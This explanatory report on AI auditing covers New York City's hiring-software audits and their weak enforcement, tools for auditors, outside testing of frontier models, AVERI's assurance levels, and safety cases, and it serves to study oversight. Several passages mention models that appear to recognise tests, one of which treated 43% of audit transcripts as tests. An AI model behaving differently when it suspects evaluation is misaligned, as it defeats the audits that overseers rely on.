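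When software scores people instead of selecting them, the audit required by the law compares the share of each group that scores above the median. Suppose 50 of 100 men and 50 of 100 women score above it, so the ratio is 1. If the employer interviews only the ten highest scorers, and eight of them are men, then 2% of the women and 8% of the men get interviews, a ratio of 0.02 / 0.08 = 0.25. The audit's ratio of 1 would be correct, but readers could learn very little from it about who gets an interview.

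### Who does the audit?

The employer in this example hires an outside firm to do its audit, and the firm must not have a financial stake in the result. An organisation's own staff can also do an internal audit, and journalists, academics or regulators can do an independent one without being invited.

Internal auditors usually have the most access. Ojewale, Steed and colleagues consider them independent of the product team they examine, but warn that their audits can give false assurance (*Towards AI Accountability Infrastructure*, 2024). Diakopoulos prefers to call a product team's check of its own work an "evaluation" or "assurance" rather than an audit (*Auditing AI Behavior*, 2026).

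Commissioned auditors are external but often depend on the client for their income. *Frontier AI Auditing* cites Enron and Wirecard, which both collapsed after accounting fraud, as a warning about auditors who earn most of their revenue from a few large clients.

Independent auditors choose their own questions but have to find their own evidence, which can be risky. In 2021, Facebook disabled the accounts of researchers who were studying its advertising algorithm with data donated by users. It suggested that a privacy agreement with the Federal Trade Commission required this, but dropped that explanation after the commission called it inaccurate. But a journalist told Ojewale's team that inside access can be a trap because it gives such a limited view, and that a system's outputs are what affect people's lives.

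### Plenty of tools for measuring

Starting in August 2022, Ojewale and colleagues searched academic studies, news articles, government reports and existing lists for tools available to AI auditors. They then looked for more tools of the kinds that seemed scarce. By September 2023 they had found 390, including software, checklists and guidebooks. They also held 27 interviews with 35 people who audit AI or build audit tools, at 24 organisations in North America and Europe.

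| Stage of an audit | Example | Tools |
|---|---|---|
| Finding harms and systems to examine | Database of AI incidents | 43 |
| Choosing and managing standards | Fairness checklist | 184 |
| Getting access through the system's operator | Test interface run by the developer | 12 |
| Collecting data independently | Software that simulates users | 42 |
| Analysing performance | SHAP | 116 |
| Communicating results | Charts of a dataset | 2 |
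| Campaigning for change | Network for people fighting benefit cuts | 13 |

The counts add up to more than 390, so some tools must belong to more than one stage. Standards and performance analysis have the most tools, but these don't necessarily give auditors what they need. Of the 184 tools for standards, only 8% included code or data, and 75 were statements of principle and similar documents. Some auditors found such resources too vague to use.

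They also doubted some methods for analysing performance. SHAP was the most popular of these tools on GitHub, and its scores are easy to misread, as earlier sections showed. Explainability tools were also harder to inspect than most, since 42% were proprietary, compared with 22% of all tools.

The team found no tools designed for managing or cleaning audit data, although an auditor at a government agency said that 90% of the work was figuring out what the tables and columns in a dataset meant and which measures to draw from them. The team also found no public registry of audit reports. Few tools helped auditors get access through the operator, and companies had built three quarters of them, so the organisations being audited often decide what an auditor can see.

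The team searched in English and recruited people mainly through its own contacts, so tools and auditors elsewhere may differ. A later workshop paper, *Technical AI Governance in Practice*, describes the same gaps in a list of over 400 tools. It also draws on 35 practitioners, so it looks more like an update of the same project than independent confirmation. It adds that evaluation tools often work in only one language and don't account for the context in which people use a system.

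Newer software automates parts of an audit. *What we learned while automating bias detection in AI hiring systems* (Galdon Clavell and González Sendino, 2025) describes a program that the pair's auditing firm, Eticas, built for audits under New York's law. They ran into problems with data requirements, the demographic groups covered and the reliability of the data. Automation makes impact ratios quicker to calculate, but it can't supply missing demographic data, such as the sex of applicants who didn't report it.

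### Did New York's employers comply?

About five months after the law took effect in July 2023, 155 students checked the websites of 391 employers. According to *Null Compliance* (2024), 18 of them (5%) had posted an audit report, and 13 (3%) had posted the notice that tells applicants about the software.

This does not mean that 95% of them broke the law. The law covers hiring software only if the employer relies on its output alone, gives that output more weight than any other factor, or lets it overrule other conclusions, including people's. Each employer decides for itself whether it is covered, and the law can cover one employer but not another that uses the same product. An employer with no published audit may use no such software, still be looking for an auditor, or have put the report on an obscure page. If only the notice is missing, the employer may have emailed it to applicants.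 Outsiders can therefore count the employers that comply but not the ones that don't, a situation *Null Compliance* calls "null compliance".

Employers' discretion may also explain why the published results look so good. The reports the students found contained 386 impact ratios, and 96% of them were above 0.8. An employer with a bad ratio has a reason not to publish it, because the fine is at most $1,500 a day for each violation, or $547,500 a year, and a discrimination case can cost much more.

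A longer search did not find many more employers. By early November 2024, after hundreds of hours of work, Gerchick and colleagues had collected 44 reports covering 116 audits. The reports covered about 2% of the Fortune 500, the largest US companies by revenue. An industry report found that more than 98% of those companies use software to track applicants, though not all such software falls under the law. The city kept no public collection of audits. Some employers and auditors replaced an old report with a new one at the same web address, and one report disappeared before the team had saved it properly.

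#### Auditing the enforcers

In December 2025, the New York State Comptroller, who audits public bodies, published a review of how New York City had enforced its AI hiring law up to June 2025 and called the enforcement "ineffective". The city's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection relied on complaints, but DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026) reports that 75% of the Comptroller's test calls to the city hotline never reached the department. In one call, the caller was told to complain to the employer accused of the violation.

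The department had also examined the published audits of 32 companies and found one problem. The Comptroller's staff examined the same audits and found at least 17 potential problems, in areas such as the auditor's independence, the data and the method. Nobody has established that all 17 were violations, but the difference is too large to be explained by a few borderline cases. Both reviews covered only companies that had published audits, not the many that hadn't.

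The department answered that it saw no evidence of widespread violations and had limited resources. Timko and Schmidt report in *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements* that the department accepted ten of the Comptroller's 13 recommendations in full and one in part. It agreed to handle complaints better and to consult the city's technology office. It would not investigate why complaints were so rare or set up a way to find violations without them, and it said only that it might review some of the potential violations. Enforcement therefore still depends largely on complaints. This is its main weakness, because applicants can rarely tell whether the law covers the software that rejected them, so they have little basis for complaining.

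WilmerHale's *Don’t Try This in New York City* (2026), a law firm's alert from November, reports that the department has since become more aggressive in its enforcement overall, under a new commissioner and with more money and staff. It is not yet clear whether this extends to hiring audits.

### Outside tests of the most capable models

*Frontier AI Auditing*, a paper led by the auditing institute AVERI, gives the most detailed comparison for frontier models and describes the situation in December 2025. Most outside evaluators had the same access as ordinary users, and only a few got early or privileged access. Some government institutes had also tried out deeper access, including to internal documents and models' chains of thought.

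Most assessments tested a system at a single point in time, and companies often updated their systems afterwards without giving evaluators access to test them again. Taking part was voluntary, and evaluators depended on the companies for access and sometimes for money. Their contracts were usually confidential, and the companies could influence when an assessment took place, what it covered and what the public learned. Some companies' system cards did not name the evaluators, so readers could not ask them about their findings.

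Some reviews were better. METR, a non-profit that tests AI models, reviewed Anthropic's report on the risk of sabotage by its models. Outsiders reviewed OpenAI's safety work for its open-weight model gpt-oss, and OpenAI and Anthropic assessed each other's systems. A rival does not depend on fees from the developer, but it may share the developer's interest in not alarming regulators. Several contributors to the AVERI paper work at METR, so the paper's favourable view of METR's review is not fully independent.

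Access may be improving. OpenAI is bringing in outside organisations to assess its models from within, and they will probably see more than most evaluators did a year earlier.

### Is black-box access enough?

People who work on audits disagree about how much access an auditor should have. Danaé Metaxa, a computer scientist interviewed in *Opening AI's black box* (Scheffler, 2026), describes an audit as a way to understand a system without direct access to its internals. By contrast, AVERI's definition of a frontier audit requires deep access to non-public information.

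The access an auditor needs depends on the claim being checked. To find out whether hiring software favours men, an auditor needs its decisions, and the model's weights would add little. Outputs are weaker evidence that a chatbot won't help anyone build a weapon. Suppose an auditor sends 1,000 randomly chosen harmful requests and the chatbot refuses them all. If it complied with 3 in 1,000 such requests, the chance of seeing no failure would still be 0.997¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 5%. Attackers also don't choose requests at random, but keep trying until one works.

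Casper, Ezell and colleagues (2024) argue in *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* that auditors need to do more than prompt a model and read its outputs. An auditor with access to the weights can retrain the chatbot on a few harmful examples and check whether it still refuses harmful requests, a test that Diakopoulos also recommends. An auditor can also test a version with the safeguards switched off to see how much harm the model could do if they failed. Auditors can't tell from prompting the public chatbot whether staff use a less restricted version. Black-box results are even less reliable if models detect that they are being tested, as some now appear to do.

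In the experiments with planted behaviours, tools that read activations often did not help the auditor. This is a reason to expect less from interpretability tools, but not a reason to withhold the weights, because auditors can retrain a model or remove its safeguards without interpreting activations.

#### The security objection

A developer can object that giving more outsiders access to the weights makes a leak more likely. *Frontier AI Auditing* acknowledges this risk and notes that at least two frontier companies have already had research secrets stolen. Somebody who steals the weights can run the model without the company's safeguards. Privacy law and export controls also restrict what some auditors may see, and an auditor who works for several rivals could accidentally pass secrets between them.

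The proposed way to protect a company's secrets is to control how auditors work. They could use monitored devices or work on the company's premises, and different auditors could examine different parts so that none of them sees everything. Banks and lawyers already handle secrets in similar ways when one company considers buying another. The tests should also run where the company cannot watch them, because otherwise it could prepare for the next audit.

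Secure hardware could protect both companies and auditors. OpenMined, which develops software for this purpose, has tried it with Anthropic and the UK AI Security Institute, but only on small systems that were not in production. The risk to company secrets is therefore a better reason to be careful about how auditors get access than to refuse it, since companies already trust many of their own employees with the same secrets.

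### AVERI's four levels of assurance

The term "audited" could describe an AI system tested with prompts for three weeks or one inspected over years. AVERI therefore proposes that every frontier AI audit state its level of assurance, which indicates how far readers can rely on the audit.

| Level | Length | Access | What it could still miss | Rough cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1, limited | Weeks to a few months | Black-box, with chains of thought and the option to switch off safety filters | Practices that differ from the documents, and any deliberate concealment | $300,000–600,000 |
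| 2, moderate | Months | Grey-box, with samples of logs and training data, and staff interviews | Secret training runs and sophisticated fraud | $1 million or more |
| 3, high | Several years | White-box for all models, with records of computing use | Extremely sophisticated deception and tampered chips | Several million dollars a year |
| 4, very high | Continuous | All of this, with hardware checks and surprise inspections | Entirely new ways to cheat | Several million dollars a year |

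At the first level, an auditor might conclude that three weeks of testing produced no evidence that the system can reliably help with new kinds of cyberattack. At the second, the auditor might repeat some of the company's internal tests and then confirm that the company followed its own release rules. The fourth level is for situations such as an agreement between the US and China, in which each side expects the other to cheat.

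Higher audit levels cover more of the company as well as more of the model. An audit can be accurate about a public chatbot and still mislead people about the developer, because the developer may run an internal version with fewer restrictions, change the chatbot's filters a week after the audit, or secure the chatbot well but not the stored weights. A model that refuses a harmful request in one chat may still carry it out when another program splits it into harmless-looking steps.

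AVERI recommends the first level as a minimum for all frontier developers and the second as a near-term goal for the leading ones. In January 2026, it considered the first level achievable immediately and expected the second to be feasible by mid-year. It thought the third might be feasible in early 2027 and the fourth in late 2027, but only with large investments. Its cost estimates are very uncertain, but $1 million is only 0.2% of the $500 million in annual revenue at which the main duties in the new state laws begin. Cost is therefore a poor reason for a large developer to stop at the first level.

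The audits that Illinois will require from 2028 seem closest to the second level, though they may fall short of it if auditors can't access a model's internals.

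## Why do the tools in use differ from stated priorities?

Much of the difference is only apparent, because experts rated tools for preventing disasters, while most users want to study data, build trust or debug a model. The clearest real gap is in testing, where experts want better tests of explanation methods but many people who use the methods don't know how to check them. The table compares O'Brien and colleagues' promise scores (out of 25) with the use described in earlier sections.

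| Tool | Experts' rating | Extent of use | Is there a gap? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Feature attribution | Not rated separately (explainability: 13.7) | 24 of 34 surveyed users | Only apparent |
| Tests of explanation methods | 17.5 | 12 of the same 34 used a quantitative measure | Yes |
| Analysis of model internals | 10.9 for features and circuits | 4 of the 34, and Anthropic before releases | No |
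| Formal verification | 11.8 | Small networks and mathematical proofs | Unclear |
| Hardware checks | 15.7 for confidential computing, 12.5 for monitoring built into hardware | On sale, but providers mostly offer logs | Partly |
| Audits | Too few ratings | 18 of 391 New York City employers had posted one | Unclear |

In a survey by Moshkovitz and colleagues, 20 of the 34 users wanted explanations to reveal patterns in data, 20 wanted them to enhance trust and 18 wanted them to help debug or improve a model. An analyst can use SHAP to find out why a sales forecast failed without contradicting an expert who doubts that SHAP will prevent a catastrophe.

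The low use of model internals matches their low rating, but not their share of published research. Mechanistic interpretability, which includes circuit tracing, was the main topic of 19% of recent conference papers on explainability, and feature attribution was the main topic of 18%. Yet among the 34 users, attribution was six times as common as mechanistic interpretability. Some of this gap is expected, because researchers move on to new topics once a tool is established.

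Raters rated confidential computing higher on importance than on tractability, so its slow adoption is roughly what they would have expected. The competition results for formal verification show what the tools can do but don't measure how many companies use them.

### What 617 papers set out to do

The conference figures come from Moshkovitz and colleagues' analysis of 617 explainability papers from three leading machine-learning conferences in 2023 and 2024, though the detailed results also list one conference from 2025.

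- 77% proposed a new method as their main contribution.
- 56% claimed to test faithfulness.
- 17% proposed a new way to measure the quality of explanations.
- 11% formally defined what they meant by explainability or interpretability.
- 11% included a user study.

The team searched abstracts for words such as "explainable" and used a language model to pick out the papers that were mainly about explaining machine learning. They then used Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash to answer 20 true-or-false questions about each paper. To check the model's answers, they answered 25 randomly chosen questions by hand and agreed with the model on 22 of them (88%).

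That is a small check on more than 12,000 answers. The true rate of agreement could plausibly be anywhere from 70% to 96%, and errors matter most for rare answers. If the model identified every real user study but also reported a user study in 5% of the papers without one, the true share of papers with user studies would be about 6%. If it missed a third of the real ones and reported no false ones, the share would be about 17%. User studies are uncommon in both cases, and errors of this size would not change the finding that most papers propose new methods.

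The model recorded only what papers claim, so the 56% includes weak tests of faithfulness. 76% of papers claimed a concrete benefit, such as finding a bug, but a demonstration in a paper doesn't mean anyone else uses the method. The team also ran the questions on 2025 papers from one computer-vision and one language-processing conference. Almost 20% of these papers included user studies, but the team did not cover human–computer interaction conferences, where such studies are more common.

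### Should goals come before methods?

Moshkovitz and colleagues argue that the field has worked in the wrong order by developing methods before deciding what they are for. If a method has no precise goal, no experiment can show that it has failed. Researchers then can't tell which methods are better, and users pick whatever is easy to install. The survey fits this account. Of the 34 users, 23.5% did not know which method to choose, 26.5% were unsure how to set its parameters and 38.2% had trouble fitting explanations into their existing work. LIME users, for instance, must choose how far from the original case its imitation should extend, but the method doesn't specify what that choice means for the explanation.

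The team gives counterfactual explanations as an example of a better approach, because anyone can check whether a proposed change alters the prediction. The team also wants researchers to test whether automatic scores predict anything useful. For example, a bank could test whether explanations with higher faithfulness scores help loan officers catch more of a model's errors. If they do, the score can replace some later user studies for that task.

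The paper doesn't call for a halt to new methods, and it answers several objections. One is that rough methods bring quick insight, and an engineer with a failing model can't wait years for a definition. The team replies that strong foundations will bring larger and more lasting gains, but that is a prediction, and the engineer still needs something today. However, quick insight is valuable only if it is true, and many of the surveyed users did not know how to check whether it was.

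Another objection is that theory often follows practice. In deep learning, people found architectures that worked long before anyone could explain why. Moshkovitz and colleagues answer that deep learning had a clear measure of progress, since everyone could see whether predictions improved, while explainability has none. This is convincing for attribution charts, which can look equally good whether they are right or wrong. It is less convincing for tasks where progress can be scored, because there practice can lead theory. For example, developers of probes that detect harmful requests can count how many labelled examples each new version catches.

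Orgad, Barez and colleagues (2026), in *Interpretability Can Be Actionable*, also think the field lacks evaluation criteria rather than methods. They would judge a finding by whether it leads people to make decisions they would not otherwise have made, though they leave room for exploratory work with no immediate use. They partly blame publishing, because conferences accept new methods without an application and reviewers may dismiss applied work as "merely engineering". Even at a 2025 workshop on actionable interpretability, 21.8% of the submitted papers were criticised by at least one reviewer as not actionable enough. These incentives could well explain why 77% of papers propose new methods, though neither team tested this.

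### Which other causes fit the evidence?

**Computing requirements** explain some choices, since zero-knowledge proofs and written descriptions of activations both take a lot of computation. But some analysis of internals takes very little. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* reports that its improved probes outperform language models at classifying requests, with less than a ten-thousandth of the computation. *Monitoring Activations for Real-Time Detection of Cyber Misuse* (2026), however, describes probes as less accurate on their own than a language model doing the same job, which is why developers often combine the two.

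Suppose checking a request costs one cent with a language model and a ten-thousandth of that with a probe. Checking a million requests with the language model costs $10,000. Running the probe on all of them costs $1, and using the language model to check the 1% that the probe flags costs another $100. This cheaper setup can replace the full check only if the probe rarely misses a harmful request, because the language model doesn't check requests the probe hasn't flagged. Developers also have to build the probe into the software that runs the model.

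**Lack of access** may help explain why attribution is popular, since LIME and Kernel SHAP need only a model's outputs. Orgad and colleagues note that most interpretability methods need the weights and activations, which the developers of the most powerful models often keep private. Developers can use these methods on their own models. For example, Anthropic's system card for Claude Mythos Preview describes large-scale monitoring of activations on transcripts from training. But the AuditBench experiments showed that access doesn't guarantee results.

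Outsiders also need expertise, which access to a model's weights would not give them. An Institute for Security and Technology survey of 111 national security experts, reported by Cybersecurity Dive, found that the US government lacks the ability to verify claims by leading AI companies. The experts worried that the government's dependence on the industry's expertise could let companies steer their own regulation.

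Trade secrets help explain why outsiders see so little, but not why a company would fail to test explanations of its own model. Examples of this secrecy include evaluators' confidential contracts and the Austrian rule that the EU's highest court rejected.

**Weak demand from buyers** is a plausible reason, but the evidence is thin. Customer requests helped in two of the studies reviewed by Deng and colleagues, while many participants in the lending experiment skipped the explanations. Neither result shows how often buyers reject a product because nobody can explain or verify it.

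**Difficulty fitting tools into live systems** has better support. *Operationalizing Responsible AI in MLOps and ML Production* (Nirujan, Paudel and Ginde, 2026) reviewed 44 studies of tools such as audit logs and automatic rules that block a model update if it fails a safety threshold. Many proposed designs or prototypes, but fewer tested them in realistic conditions. The tools also tended to cover isolated stages of a model's development and use, so warnings from a live model were rarely linked to its training records or to a person responsible for acting on them. Another team might have chosen different studies, because the two reviewers agreed only slightly more often than chance when they first judged which papers to include after reading them in full.

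The best-supported cause is that **behavioural testing is an easier substitute** for examining a model's internals. Testing a model with prompts requires no access to its weights, reveals few secrets and is easy to repeat after an update. In AuditBench, the three most successful tools did not use the model's activations. Orgad and colleagues cite a benchmark in which prompting and extra training often controlled a model's behaviour better than interpretability methods did. When Anthropic released Claude Fable 5.1, it cited outside tests by METR as consistent with its view that the model posed a low risk in automated AI research.

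The use of tests for dangerous abilities largely matches stated priorities, since experts rated these tests near the top. These tests are weakest when a model recognises that it is being tested, which is also when analysis of its internals is hardest to check.

### Making understanding part of the decision

To justify releasing a model, a developer can present a safety case, which is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that the system is safe enough. A good safety case used to be a sign that the people who wrote it understood the system. In *Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions*, Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues (2026) warn that this may no longer be true, because companies are in a hurry and AI can write a coherent case that nobody in the company understands. They propose that developers document and assess understanding separately,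 in two documents.

Experts write the **Understanding Basis**, which contains the safety argument and the reasons to think that argument is good enough for the decision. The argument has to be consistent and based on evidence, and its simplifications have to be accurate enough for the purpose. The experts also have to explain any conflict with outside knowledge.

The decision-maker writes the **Personal Understanding Statement**, claiming a sufficient understanding of the safety argument, the system and its surroundings, the decision and its consequences, and why this is the right decision to be considering. For each, they should be able to trace the reasoning, explain it in plain words, predict what would happen if something changed, challenge weak points and say how the case could be revised. They can rely on experts for parts they can't reconstruct themselves, but they must justify that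 trust.

The statement also lists what the decision-maker does not understand and whether the decision depends on it. Suppose an executive is deciding whether to release a model that internally treated 43% of audit transcripts as tests, as Claude Mythos 5.2 did. The executive may not know how a sparse autoencoder works. That gap is harmless if the decision depends only on the autoencoder's results and others have shown those results to be reliable. It is more serious if the executive doesn't know whether the model behaves worse when it doesn't suspect a test, because the decision depends on that. The executive would then have to find out, justify relying on somebody who knows, or put off the decision.

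To follow the proposal, a developer would need:

- a safety case and a named person who is accountable for the decision
- time for experts to revise the case when the decision-maker finds a gap
- tests of the decision-maker, such as defending the case without AI help or finding the flaw in a plausible AI-written argument
- a record, open to inspection by a third party, that ends in a verdict of sufficient, sufficient with reservations, or insufficient.

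Businesses that build on a developer's model would also benefit from a safety case for that model, but Barrett and colleagues say leading developers do not currently make one available.

Four people tried the method for 12 weeks on a fictional robotics company that originally planned to use Google's Gemini 2.5 throughout the company. The team found problems in Google DeepMind's published safety case for the model and could not fix them, so it limited the plan to a coding agent for product software. It later decided to invest in more controls and evidence instead of deploying the agent. Team members also discovered gaps in their own understanding while preparing the personal statements, even though they had worked on the Understanding Basis.

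The trial suggests that the method can improve a plan. It doesn't show whether the method can identify a decision-maker who lacks understanding, because the team designed the tests but nobody took them. The company was also fictional, so a verdict of "insufficient" would not have delayed a product or cost anyone money.

If a developer adopted the method, someone would have to use its explanations and test results to make a specific decision, which is the kind of purpose that Moshkovitz and colleagues find missing. The method would not make the explanations faithful or give outsiders access to the model. Time pressure makes the method necessary but also gives companies a reason to skip it, so an auditor or regulator may have to insist on seeing the record.
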